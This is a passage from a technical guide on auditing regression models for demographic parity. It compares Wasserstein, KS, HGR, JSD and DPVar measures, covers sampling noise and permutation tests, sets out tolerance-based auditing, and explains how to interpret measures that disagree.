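Halving every grade's distance from the average raises the ratio between the groups' pass rates from 2.1 to 3.3, because the pass mark is now further out in the tail. The scale-invariant measures stay the same and the mean gap halves, so by either kind of measure, the predictions look no worse than the target. An institution that replaces human grades with compressed model grades should therefore recheck its pass marks, even if an audit has found no increase in dependence.

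### Measures in the units of the prediction

The mean gap is the simplest measure that depends on scale, but it misses differences in spread, which the Wasserstein distance includes. For two groups, the Wasserstein distance is the average absolute difference between predictions paired by rank, lowest with lowest, second-lowest with second-lowest and so on. It also equals the area between the two groups' CDFs.

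In the running example, group B's distribution is group A's shifted by five points, so every pair differs by 5 points and the Wasserstein distance is 5 points. In the variant with equal means, the distance is 4.0 points, because the two groups' lowest predictions are far apart, as are their highest. The distance is never less than the gap between the group means.

In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn explain the difference between the Wasserstein and KS distances in terms of how predictions affect people's welfare. The KS distance is the largest possible gap between the groups' average welfare if welfare depends only on whether a person's prediction is above or below some cut-off. The Wasserstein distance is the largest possible gap if a one-point change in the prediction changes welfare by at most one unit. They conclude that there is no objective reason to prefer KS in general.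 The KS assumption seems better for admissions and the Wasserstein assumption for prices.

Becker and colleagues divide the Wasserstein distance by the length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, the running example's distance becomes 0.05, so the groups' acceptance rates differ by 5 percentage points on average for a cut-off chosen at random from the scale. They also propose a version for rankings, which uses a randomly chosen person's score as the cut-off. The average difference is then 26 percentage points, because most people score near the middle, where the groups differ most.

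The objecting paper's own measure is Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI). In its simplest form, it is the absolute slope of a straight line fitted to the predictions as a function of the attribute:

GeDI = |Cov(S, Ŷ) / Var(S)|.

For two groups coded 0 and 1, GeDI is the gap between the groups' mean predictions. For age, it is the average change in the premium per year of age, so an insurer that halves all differences between premiums also halves its GeDI. The auditor can account for curved relationships by including powers of age, and GeDI is then the sum of the absolute coefficients.

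That sum can depend heavily on how the auditor codes age. The earlier U-shaped premium of 400 + (age − 50)² / 2 euros has coefficients of −50 for age and 0.5 for age squared, so its GeDI is 50.5. If the auditor instead codes age as years from 50, the coefficients are 0 and 0.5, and GeDI is 0.5 for the same premiums. The curved version is therefore useful only for comparing models that use the same coding of age.

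Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, avoid this problem with DPVar, the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute:

DPVar = Var(E[Ŷ | S]).

In the running example, each group's average is 2.5 points from the overall average, so DPVar is 6.25 and its square root is 2.5 points. For the U-shaped premium, the square root is 134 euros regardless of how the auditor codes age. DPVar also works for several numerical attributes at once. Petrulionyte and colleagues estimate it by training a network to predict Ŷ from S. To avoid overfitting, they split the data and swap the halves, as an auditor can do for HGR.

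DPVar is zero whenever the group averages are equal, even if the spreads or tails differ. Petrulionyte and colleagues see this as an advantage when only differences in averages matter, because requiring full independence can reduce accuracy for no benefit. Dividing DPVar by the variance of the predictions makes it scale-invariant again. With two groups, the result is the squared Pearson correlation, which is 6% for the running example's target and 20% for its predictions.

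| | Target | Everything halved | Gap kept (running example) | Equal means, unequal spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap and simplest GeDI | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Square root of DPVar | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| KS distance | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.383 | 0.161 |
| Becker and colleagues' ranking version | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.260 | 0.102 |

In the running example, the measures in points are the same for the predictions as for the target, while the two scale-invariant measures are nearly twice as large. People who pay a price based on the prediction therefore face the same average gap as in the target, but those who compete for a place face a much larger disadvantage.

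### What to report

An auditor who has outcomes as well as predictions should report the spread ratio for the whole population and for each group. If the overall ratio is low, standardized measures may differ greatly between Y and Ŷ. If the ratio varies by group, predictions may be compressed more in some groups than in others. Tierny and colleagues recommend a similar check, computing R² separately in each group and averaging the results, because a single overall R² can hide a poor fit in one group.

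The auditor should also compute every dependence measure on both Y and Ŷ, using the same people and a method that adapts to each variable's scale. In the running example, the KS distance is 0.197 for Y and 0.383 for Ŷ, while the mean gap is 5 points for both. λ and b explain the increase in KS distance. If the groups barely differ in Y, λ is a ratio of two small numbers and has little meaning.

The results for Y are useful for comparison but do not define what is fair. Mohamed and Schuller decline to subtract the target's mutual information from the predictions' because doing so would assume that the human ratings are unbiased. If human graders are inconsistent, their random errors also increase the spread of Y and lower its standardized gap, so the model's predictions look more dependent by comparison.

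If the audit finds too much dependence, rescaling all the predictions together can change the gap in the original units but can't reduce a scale-invariant measure. Some recalibrations do more than rescale. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-graded essays to map model scores onto the human scale, and their most accurate method combined three models' scores with essay length. This method raised the share of top essays that received a 5 or 6 from 9% to 71%. Adding length changes the order of the essays, so it can also change the dependence if one group tends to write longer essays.

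Rescaling each group separately can reduce any of these measures. Tierny and colleagues subtract each group's average prediction, divide by the group's standard deviation, then multiply by the average standard deviation and add the overall average. In the lending example, this multiplies the spread of group A's predictions by 1.5 and group B's by 0.75, so that both have a standard deviation of 7.5. The KS distance and HGR fall to zero, and the mean squared error rises by 6.25. In the running example, shifting each group's predictions by 2.5 points is enough, and this also raises the mean squared error by 6.25.

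On real data, where the predictions aren't exactly normal, some dependence remains:

| | KS distance before | KS distance after | Prediction error before | Prediction error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in communities | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Law students' grades | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Blood pressure in intensive care | 0.15 | 0.03 | 10.3 | 10.4 |

This method requires each person's group at prediction time, and Zhao notes that rules often prohibit using sensitive data in this way. Mohamed and Schuller instead rescale the training labels by group, so the finished model doesn't need the attribute. For openness, this cut the correlation between the predictions and being female from 0.26 to 0.07, with almost no loss of accuracy. Rescaling works less well when the groups' label distributions differ in shape, because it matches only their means and standard deviations.

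## Sampling noise, tolerance limits and small groups

The KS distance, JSD and HGR can't be negative, so sampling noise makes their estimates positive on average even when predictions are independent of the group. The KS distance takes the largest chance gap between the two CDFs, JSD adds up chance differences over all the bins, and the search for f and g in HGR fits chance patterns in the sample.

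Suppose group A has 5,000 people and group B has either 50 or 5,000. The table compares each measure's approximate noise floor with its population value in the running example. JSD uses ten bins and gives the groups equal weight, and HGR uses a polynomial of degree 5.

| | Noise floor, 50 in B | Population value, 50 in B | Noise floor, 5,000 in B | Population value, 5,000 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
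| KS distance | 0.12 | 0.383 | 0.017 | 0.383 |
| JSD in bits | 0.033 | 0.157 | 0.0006 | 0.157 |
| HGR | 0.030 | 0.125 | 0.021 | 0.452 |

For groups of size n and m, the KS noise floor is about 0.87 × √((n + m) / (nm)), so it depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, as does the critical value of the KS test.

The HGR noise floor depends on the total number of people and hardly changes between the two cases. But HGR itself is much lower when one group is tiny, so noise makes up a larger part of the estimate. A more flexible estimator increases that part further. With 50 people in group B, a polynomial of degree 20 would raise the noise floor to 0.06, half the population value.

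### Subtracting the noise

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives a correction that applies to the weighted JSD, which equals mutual information. Mutual information is the entropy of the predictions plus the entropy of the groups, minus their joint entropy. In a sample of n people, each entropy is underestimated by about (number of cells − 1) / 2n nats. The joint table has the most cells, so its entropy is underestimated the most, and subtracting it makes the mutual information estimate too high. The excess is the same (bins − 1) × (groups − 1) / 2n nats that a histogram adds by chance, and Bâ subtracts it from the estimate. For 200 people from the running example and ten bins, the estimate averages about 0.19 bits and the correction is 0.03 bits, which leaves roughly the population value of 0.16.

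The correction fails when the bins are nearly empty. If each of 200 people is in a separate bin, the estimated JSD for two groups of equal size is always 1 bit and the correction is 0.72, so the corrected value is 0.28 whatever the true value is. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same failure in measurements of neural networks. Where the data were sparse, the correction averaged 3.7 bits and some corrected values were negative. Where the uncorrected estimates were most biased, they also varied least between runs, so agreement between runs does not guarantee accuracy.

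When HGR is computed for two groups with a polynomial, the adjusted R² reported by regression software corrects HGR² in a similar way. The KS distance has no correction this simple, because chance adds less to it when the real gap is large. For example, subtracting the noise floor of 0.12 from a measured distance of 0.383 would remove far too much.

### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates the noise floor for any measure by creating data in which no dependence exists:

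1. Fix the bins, polynomial degree or other settings, and compute the measure on the real data.
2. Shuffle the values of S among the people and leave the predictions in place. The groups keep their sizes, but the shuffle breaks any link between Ŷ and S.
3. Compute the measure again in exactly the same way. For HGR, this includes fitting f and g afresh.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled values.
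5. Take their average as the noise floor. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled values at least as high as the real one, divided by 1,000.

A small KS distance between large groups can be much stronger evidence of dependence than a larger distance measured with a small group. Suppose one audit measures a distance of 0.14 with 50 people in group B, and another measures 0.05 with 5,000 people in each group. In the first audit, about 27% of shuffles would give 0.14 or more, so the result could easily be chance. In the second, almost certainly none of the 999 shuffles would reach 0.05, so the p-value would be 0.001.

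If Ŷ and S are independent, every shuffle is as likely as the real arrangement, so a permutation test has the correct false alarm rate whatever the distribution of the predictions. But DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, warn that this holds only when testing whether the groups have the same distribution, not for the weaker hypothesis that they have the same mean.

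The variant of the running example with equal means and unequal spreads shows how large the error can be. Suppose group A has 5,000 people, whose predictions have a standard deviation of 5, and group B has 50, whose predictions have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the mean gap is then 1.42 points. Shuffling the group labels distributes group B's extreme predictions across both groups, so the estimated standard error is only 0.72. A test of the mean gap at the 5% level would therefore reject about 32% of the time, although the means are equal. A rejection would be correct evidence that the predictions depend on group, but it wouldn't show that one group scores higher on average.

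DiCiccio and colleagues address this by dividing the gap by its estimated standard error, in the real data and in every shuffle. They tested the correction on false-negative rates, with 200 people per group and equal true rates. The ordinary permutation test wrongly rejected equality 12.2% of the time, and the corrected test did so 4.9% of the time.

A permutation test also misses the kinds of dependence that its measure misses. In another simulation from the same paper, the spread of a model's errors depended on the attribute but the correlation was zero. FairTest, which runs a permutation test on Pearson's correlation, rejected independence in only 1% of samples, below the 5% expected under independence.

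### What the bootstrap adds

The permutation test shows what values to expect without dependence. To estimate the margin of error around the measured value, the auditor can use the bootstrap, which makes a new sample of the same size from each group by drawing with replacement, then recalculates the measure. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an interval that is a reasonable guide when the dependence is well above the noise floor.

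The bootstrap interval is misleading when the true value is near zero. If 200 people's predictions are independent of their group, the true JSD is zero, but the JSD estimated with ten bins averages 0.03 bits. Resampling this already noisy sample adds a second round of noise, so the bootstrap values average about 0.065 bits. Nearly all of them are above zero, so the interval excludes the true value. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) finds the same problem in summaries of how much a model's performance varies between groups. Its correction subtracts the noise twice, once for the original sample and once for the resampling.

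When bootstrapping HGR, the auditor also has to split the sample before resampling. Otherwise, copies of the same person can land in both halves, and f and g are no longer tested only on new people.

### Three questions to ask of a sample

An auditor may ask whether any dependence exists, how large it is, and whether it is below a limit fixed in advance. Each question needs a different calculation. The table shows the results for the two audits above, using a limit of 0.10 on the KS distance and margins of error from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality.

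| | 50 in B, measured KS 0.14 | 5,000 in B, measured KS 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any dependence? | Not established (p = 0.27) | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| How large is it? | Between 0 and 0.37 | Between 0.01 and 0.09 |
| Is it below 0.10? | Not established | Yes |

The model that fails the significance test is therefore the only one known to be within the limit.

### Why passing a test does not show fairness

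Two other papers also treat a non-significant result as proof of fairness, as Gursoy and Kakadiaris do. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, issue a "certificate of fairness" if their test finds no significant disparity, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) draws the same inference about university admissions.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two groups' predictions are the same, because a test can miss a real difference. Suppose group B's average prediction is one point lower than group A's, and predictions in each group have a standard deviation of 5. With 50 people in group B and 5,000 in group A, a test of the means would miss the gap about 70% of the time. Gursoy and Kakadiaris argue that their permutation test works well in small samples because ten people are enough for significance at the 1% level. But with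 five people per group, the result is significant at that level only if the observed grouping is the most extreme of the 252 possible ways to divide the ten people, or its mirror image.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes how auditors often compare the measured gap in selection rates with a fixed threshold, which treats a group of ten like a group of 10,000. If a fair rule accepts 10% of people regardless of group, it has a 35% chance of accepting nobody in a group of ten. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) likewise finds that sample size alone can bias common fairness metrics.

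Ferrara and colleagues replace the threshold with a significance test. For small groups they use a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely and then updates their probabilities with the observed counts. They calculate that if a system refuses 90% of the population and every member of a group, the test can detect the group's disadvantage only if the group has at least 35 members. The acceptable amount of inequality should be the same for groups of every size, although an auditor should be less certain about small ones.

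### Tolerance-based auditing

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, keep both the limit and the statistical test. The auditor chooses a disparity ε, such as a gap in selection rates, specifies which direction is harmful, and sets a limit ε₀ before seeing the data. The hypotheses are

H₀: 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀

H₁: ε > ε₀.

The first procedure, violation certification, is for formal findings, where a false accusation could do serious harm. For a given disparity, it finds the most nearly equal weights on individual people that produce that disparity. The further these weights are from equal, the worse the disparity fits the data. The procedure then compares the best fit within the tolerance limit with the best fit overall. This gives a lower confidence bound for ε, and the auditor certifies a violation only if the bound is above ε₀.

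Their second procedure, sensitivity screening, is for early warnings, where missing a violation is costlier than a false alarm. It accepts more false alarms, especially close to the limit. For the more sensitive of its two versions, with the settings Tang and colleagues use, the chances of a flag in large samples are:

| True disparity | Certification | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the limit | Close to 0% | 5% |
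| Exactly at the limit | 5% | 13% |
| Clearly above the limit | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

Tang and colleagues apply both procedures to COMPAS. Among defendants the tool rated high-risk, they compare the reoffending rates of Black and white defendants. This checks sufficiency rather than demographic parity, but the decision works the same way. At the 90% confidence level, the rate is at least 2.51 percentage points higher for Black defendants. The auditor would therefore certify a violation of a 1-point limit but not of a 3-point limit.

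The bound seems too high because the method treats the white defendants' rate as almost exactly known. In the data that the news organization ProPublica published, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants rated high-risk reoffended (63.0%), compared with 505 of 854 white defendants (59.1%). Most of the sampling error comes from the smaller white group. Allowing for error in both rates lowers the bound to about 1.3 points at the 90% level and 0.6 at the 95% level. Tang and colleagues certify a violation of the 1-point limit at both levels, but with this allowance the violation holds only at the 90% level.

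Failing to certify a violation doesn't certify compliance. To show compliance, the auditor has to take as the null hypothesis that the disparity is at or above the limit ε₀, and find evidence against it. In practice, the upper confidence bound on the disparity has to be below ε₀.

Suppose a system accepts about half of all applicants, and the measured acceptance rates of two groups differ by 6 points. With 5,000 people in each group, the 90% confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 7.6 points. We can therefore conclude that the system meets a 10-point limit and violates a 3-point limit, with a 5% risk of error for each conclusion. If one group has only 50 people, the interval runs from −5.7 to 17.7 points, and we can draw neither conclusion.

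An auditor therefore needs a reasonably large group to show compliance, even when the system is perfectly fair. For an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 10 points in either direction, the smaller group needs about 210 people, however large the other group is. If it has fewer, the auditor can combine several years of data or report an inconclusive result.

### Testing many groups and attributes

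An auditor who tests each of 26 independent groups at the 5% level has a 74% chance of at least one false alarm when no group differs. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so the auditor flags a group only if its p-value is below 0.0019. With this stricter threshold, each group needs about twice as many people for the same 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

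The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It is designed to keep the average share of false flags among all flags below 5%, so it allows a few false flags when there are many real findings. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the second-smallest with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The auditor then flags every group in that order, up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its threshold.

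With six groups and p-values of 0.002, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030, 0.20 and 0.70, the thresholds are 0.008, 0.017, 0.025, 0.033, 0.042 and 0.05. The procedure flags the first four groups, while Bonferroni flags only the first. Tang and colleagues prove that combining the procedure with certification controls false flags in large samples if the groups don't overlap and the reference value is known. The proof doesn't cover an audit that tests women, Black people and Black women separately, because those groups overlap.

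They simulated audits of 1,000 people divided into 26 groups of about 38, with the limit set at 0.25 standard deviations. When every group exceeded the limit by 0.2 standard deviations, certification with Benjamini-Hochberg found only 12% of the violations, whereas a test of one such group alone would detect its violation about a third of the time. Screening found 46% of the violations, but when every group was exactly at the limit, it produced at least one false flag in 90% of the simulated audits.

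Choosing a boundary is also a form of multiple testing. *Simplifying the mosaic description of DNA sequences* uses JSD to find where a DNA sequence changes character. Because the method picks the cut with the highest divergence, it adjusts the significance calculation for the search. An auditor who tries several age boundaries and keeps the one with the highest JSD needs a similar adjustment.

### Reporting the worst pair

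Many audits report only the largest difference between any two groups. This keeps an average from hiding a serious disparity, but chance alone produces a larger maximum difference when there are more groups.

Suppose ten groups of 50 people have the same distribution of predictions, with a standard deviation of 5. The gap between the highest and lowest group means will be about 2.2 points on average, although the true gap is zero. With 5,000 people per group, it would be 0.22 points. If the groups differ in size, the pair with the largest gap will tend to include a small group. Lum and colleagues note that in Adult, a standard dataset on income, many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

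Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part due to sampling. In the example, the ten averages have a variance of about 0.5, and the expected sampling variance is 25 / 50 = 0.5, so the corrected variance is about zero. This estimates the overall variation between groups correctly, but it doesn't show which group is worst off. They also object to leaving out small groups, because that can further marginalize people who are already disadvantaged.

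An auditor who needs to find the pair of groups that differ most can build the search into the permutation test. Each shuffle moves a person's sex, ethnicity and other attributes together, and the auditor records the largest difference among all pairs. The largest difference in the real data is significant only if it exceeds what these shuffles usually produce. For the KS distance, the auditor should first multiply each pair's distance by √(nm / (n + m)), where n and m are the group sizes, because otherwise the smallest groups will dominate the maximum. The first sample tends to exaggerate the selected pair's gap because the auditor chose the pair for its large gap, but a new sample can give a fair estimate.

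### Deriving a limit from its consequences

HGR and JSD have no established general limit comparable to the four-fifths rule for selection rates. Giuliani and Lombardi limited HGR to 0.3 in their experiments as a setting for training models, not as an estimate of acceptable harm. A universal limit would be hard to justify, because the same HGR can result from a moderate difference between two large groups or from a few people whose predictions are completely separate from everyone else's.

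It is easier to start from a consequence. Suppose a regulator decides that no common cut-off may accept two groups at rates more than 5 percentage points apart, which means at most 50 fewer acceptances per 1,000 applicants. The limit on the KS distance is then 0.05. HGR is at least 2√(pq) times the KS distance, so an HGR no higher than 2√(pq) × 0.05 guarantees compliance. JSD can't be lower than the JSD of the accept-or-reject decisions alone, which gives a similar guarantee:

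| Largest allowed gap in selection rates | KS limit | HGR limit, equal groups | HGR limit, B only 10% | JSD limit in bits, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0018 |
| 10 points | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.0072 |
| 20 points | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.029 |

These limits apply to population values, so the upper confidence bound, not just the estimate, has to be below them. A model that exceeds an HGR or JSD limit may still comply, because both measures also include differences that don't lead to unequal selection rates at any single cut-off. The KS distance is therefore the natural choice for this kind of limit.

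The JSD limits are also hard to check. With ten bins and 3,600 people, the noise floor is 0.0018 bits, as high as the limit for a 5-point gap. An auditor who compared uncorrected estimates with that limit would fail many perfectly fair models.

If the cut-off is known, the auditor can test the groups' selection rates at that cut-off directly. The limit on the gap should then reflect how many people the system accepts. A 5-point gap may be tolerable between rates of 50% and 55%, but between 5% and 10% it means one group is twice as likely to be accepted. If the model predicts a premium, the regulator can set the limit in euros and apply it to the mean gap or the Wasserstein distance.

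## Reading measures that disagree

In the running example, the same five-point shift gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.45, a KS distance of 0.383, an HGR of 0.452 and a JSD of 0.161 bits. An auditor might mistake the lower JSD for a much milder result. For two groups of equal size, a few inequalities connect these measures and help an auditor tell a real conflict from a difference in scale or an estimation error.

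### How the measures are connected

The total variation distance (TV) compares the share of each group whose predictions fall in a given set, such as "below 43 or above 57", and takes the largest difference over all sets. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) defines the KS distance in the same way, but with only sets of the form "at or below t". Allowing more sets can't lower the maximum, so KS ≤ TV.

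To connect TV with HGR, let η again be the chance that a person with a given prediction belongs to group B, and let x = 2η − 1. Then x is 0 if the prediction reveals nothing about the group, 1 if it proves membership of B and −1 if it proves membership of A. Three of the measures are averages over the whole population:

- TV is the average of |x|.
- HGR² is the average of x².
- JSD is the average of 1 − h(η), where h(η) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the person's group.

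The average of |x| can't exceed the square root of the average of x², so TV ≤ HGR. Together with the earlier result, this gives

KS ≤ TV ≤ HGR.

For JSD, the quantity 1 − h(η) always lies between 0.72x² and x². A prediction of 60 in the running example has η = 0.88, so x² is 0.58 and 1 − h(η) is 0.47, which is between 0.42 and 0.58. Averaging over everyone gives

0.72 × HGR² ≤ JSD ≤ HGR².

The exact constant is 1/(2 ln 2). Nishiyama (2022), in *On Relations Between Tight Bounds for Symmetric f-Divergences and Binary Divergences*, proves a slightly tighter lower bound, 1 − h((1 + HGR)/2), which predictions that take only two values can reach. For the running example, this bound is 0.153 bits, compared with 0.147 from the simpler formula.

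In the last of the table's four cases, a model gives group A only the grades 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and group B only 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, each equally often.

| Two equal groups | Spearman | KS | TV | HGR | JSD in bits | Range for JSD given HGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.45 | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.452 | 0.161 | 0.147 to 0.204 |
| Equal means, unequal spreads | 0 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.400 | 0.134 | 0.115 to 0.160 |
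| 5% of B get a top score that nobody else gets | 0.04 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.018 to 0.026 |
| Odd grades for A, even grades for B | 0.17 | 0.200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 to 1 |

For two groups of equal size, HGR and JSD can hardly disagree once the auditor compares JSD with the square of HGR. An HGR of 0.10 limits JSD to 0.01 bits, so if an audit reports that HGR alongside a JSD of 0.05 bits, at least one estimate must be wrong. Similarly, a KS distance above HGR means that noise has inflated the KS distance or that the HGR estimator is too rigid to fit the pattern.

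If the groups differ in size, the auditor can weight them equally and use the same inequalities. Asoodeh and colleagues prove that, without reweighting, HGR² is at least 2^JSD − 1 for two groups of any size. If age and prediction are jointly normal, they show that HGR² is at most 1 − 2^(−2I), where I is the mutual information in bits, and the standard formula for the mutual information of two normal variables shows that the two sides are equal. In this case, even 0.068 bits of mutual information corresponds to a correlation of 0.3.

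### When the disagreement is real

When two equally sized normal groups have the same spread and differ by a small shift, the four measures have fixed proportions. Spearman's coefficient is about equal to HGR, the KS distance is about 0.8 times HGR, and JSD is about 0.72 times HGR². An auditor who finds these proportions is probably seeing a simple shift, and reporting all four measures adds little. Other proportions suggest a difference in shape, location or direction.

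The shape matters because the KS distance can understate differences that change sign along the scale. KS equals the total variation distance (TV) if the two groups' densities cross only once, but it can be as low as TV/k if they cross k times. In the example where one group gets odd grades and the other gets even grades, no cut-off produces a gap of more than 20 percentage points, even though each grade reveals the person's group.

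HGR and JSD depend on where the groups' score distributions differ, because they give extra weight to scores that almost prove membership of a group. In the table's third case, 5% of group B receive a score that nobody in group A receives, with a KS distance of 0.05 and an HGR of 0.16. An ordinary shift in scores with the same KS distance would have an HGR of 0.06 and a JSD about one ninth as large.

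Most conflicts between rank correlations and the other measures arise because rank correlations depend on the direction of the differences between groups. If C is the chance that a random member of B scores above a random member of A, then C − 0.5 is the average gap between the two groups' CDFs, with gaps in favour of A counted as negative. This average can be zero when large gaps cancel out, but its size can't exceed the KS distance.

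### Comparisons across many models

Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024), in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, checked how often measures disagree in practice. They trained 22 models on each of the three tasks from their later density-ratio study. The sensitive attribute was race for predicting law students' grades and crime, and gender for predicting insurance costs. They scored every model with four measures of demographic parity: the KS distance, HGR, the average density ratio, and the check by Agarwal and colleagues, which turns regression into classification with many classes.

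The table shows the rank correlations between the resulting scores.

| Measures compared | Law school | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal's check and KS | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Agarwal's check and HGR | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| KS and HGR | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Agarwal's check and density ratio | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| KS and density ratio | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| HGR and density ratio | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

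Almajed and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure can change which model, or which method of reducing bias, looks better. They advise using several measures and call for research into more reliable ones.

The four measures are not quite approximations of one quantity, although the study treats them that way. Agarwal's check and the KS distance both compare CDFs, so their close agreement is unsurprising. HGR and the average density ratio respond to other features of the distributions, so they could rank models differently even if every estimate were perfect. The study can't separate these differences from estimation error because nobody knows the true values for these models. Estimation error is probably part of the explanation, since Almajed and colleagues later found weak or negative correlations between some estimators of the same density ratio.

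Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *General procedure to measure fairness in regression problems*, compared two simpler measures on 11 datasets. One is the gap between the groups' average predictions, with predictions rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The other is the gap between the shares of each group on the favourable side of a cut-off, which they count as fair if it is no more than 0.1. They trained linear models and decision trees on each dataset. Three of the datasets show how the measures can diverge:

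| Dataset and attribute | Mean gap, linear | Gap at the cut-off, linear | Mean gap, tree | Gap at the cut-off, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades, race | 0.081 | 0.572 | 0.082 | 0.215 |
| School grades, gender | 0.040 | 0.146 | 0.044 | 0.139 |
| Parkinson's symptoms, gender | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.078 |

For law students, the linear model and the tree have almost the same mean gap, but the linear model's gap at the cut-off is more than twice as large, probably because its predictions are less spread out. If both sets of predictions were roughly normal, with the cut-off between the group means, standard deviations of 0.05 for the linear model and 0.15 for the tree would produce gaps close to these.

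The linear model of Parkinson's symptoms has a larger mean gap than the linear model of school grades but a much smaller gap at the cut-off. This is probably because the Parkinson's cut-off of 17.1 is near one end of a scale from 7 to 55, and few patients have scores on the favourable side of it.

Moving the cut-off can also change the result for a single model. For predictions of how recently people had used cocaine, the gap between men and women was 5 percentage points at the mean, 10 at a cut-off for use within the past year and 18 at the median, which separated people who had ever used it from those who hadn't. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues conclude that each cut-off creates a different problem, so a fairness result applies only to the cut-off used to obtain it. They also note that there is no general threshold for an acceptable mean gap.

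In one hiring case, the cut-off in the rule differed from the one the company used. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city first proposed comparing groups' average scores, but later switched to comparing the share of each group that scored above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, tested both methods on scores from ten models for 77,460 job candidates. The company selected candidates who scored at least 50 out of 100.

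The median and the real cut-off led to different conclusions under the four-fifths rule in four of 20 combinations of model and attribute. In three of these, the violation appeared only at the real cut-off. For one model, the selection rate for candidates of two or more ethnicities was 85% of the highest group's rate at the median but 75% at the real cut-off. The ratio of average scores, the city's original measure, was 89%, so it would not have shown the violation either.

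### Common patterns and their causes

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High HGR, rank correlation near zero | A U-shaped relationship with age, or two groups with unequal spreads | Plots of f and g, and each group's standard deviation |
| Low KS, high JSD | Differences that alternate along the scale, or bins that are too narrow | The JSD after shuffling S, with the same bins |
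| High HGR, low JSD | A very small group with scores of its own | The number of people with those scores |
| Significant KS test, tiny distance | A large sample | Whether the upper confidence bound is below the limit |
| Large KS distance, test not significant | A small group | Nothing more in this sample: the result is inconclusive |
| High HGR, negligible mean gap | Unequal spreads, or predictions that are almost constant | Standard deviations, and HGR after rounding to a meaningful unit |
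| Higher KS for the predictions than for the target, with the same mean gap | Under-dispersed predictions | The spread ratio in each group |
| Mean gap and rank correlation with opposite signs | A few extreme predictions | The highest and lowest individual predictions |
| KS above HGR, with equal groups | An HGR estimator that is too rigid, or noise in KS | A more flexible estimator, and the noise floor of both |
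| High HGR on the data used for fitting, low on new data | Overfitting | Whether f and g have the same shape in both halves |

It is best to check for estimation problems first, because they can look like most of the other patterns. For example, 100 people per group and 50 bins can produce low KS with high JSD, which may look like a subtle difference in shape, even when the predictions are independent of the group.

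### Matching the measure to the use of the score

When two correct measures disagree, which one matters more depends on how the score will be used. Filippi and colleagues recommend treating the model as a classifier if the cut-off is known, using ranking measures if an employer works down a list, and examining the whole distribution if the use is undecided. For prices and salaries, the measure needs to be in the same units as the prediction.

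| Use of the prediction | Main measure | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| People pay or receive the amount | Mean gap in units | Wasserstein distance |
| A ranking for a fixed number of places | Selection rates for that number of places | Chance C, in case the number changes |
| One known cut-off | Gap and ratio of selection rates there | The same figures at nearby cut-offs |
| Unknown or several uses | KS distance and where it occurs | HGR and a plot of the CDFs |

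HGR is useful when it isn't known how the predictions will be used, because a decision rule can have more than one cut-off. A bank might offer a loan only to people with middling scores, since those with the best scores can borrow more cheaply elsewhere. The gap in selection rates can't exceed TV for any rule that uses only the prediction and treats both groups alike, and HGR is at least as large as TV when the groups are the same size. For groups of equal size, an HGR of 0.10 therefore guarantees a gap of at most 10 percentage points under any such rule, whereas a KS distance of 0.10 guarantees this only for rules with a single cut-off.

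Filippi and colleagues also propose that, when the acceptance rate is unknown, auditors report the share of all possible acceptance rates at which a group passes the four-fifths rule. In the running example, group A passes only if the institution accepts at least 86% of people, so its share is 0.14. An auditor who knows the acceptance rate will be between 10% and 30% can restrict the calculation to that range, where group A never passes.

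### Parity in only part of the distribution

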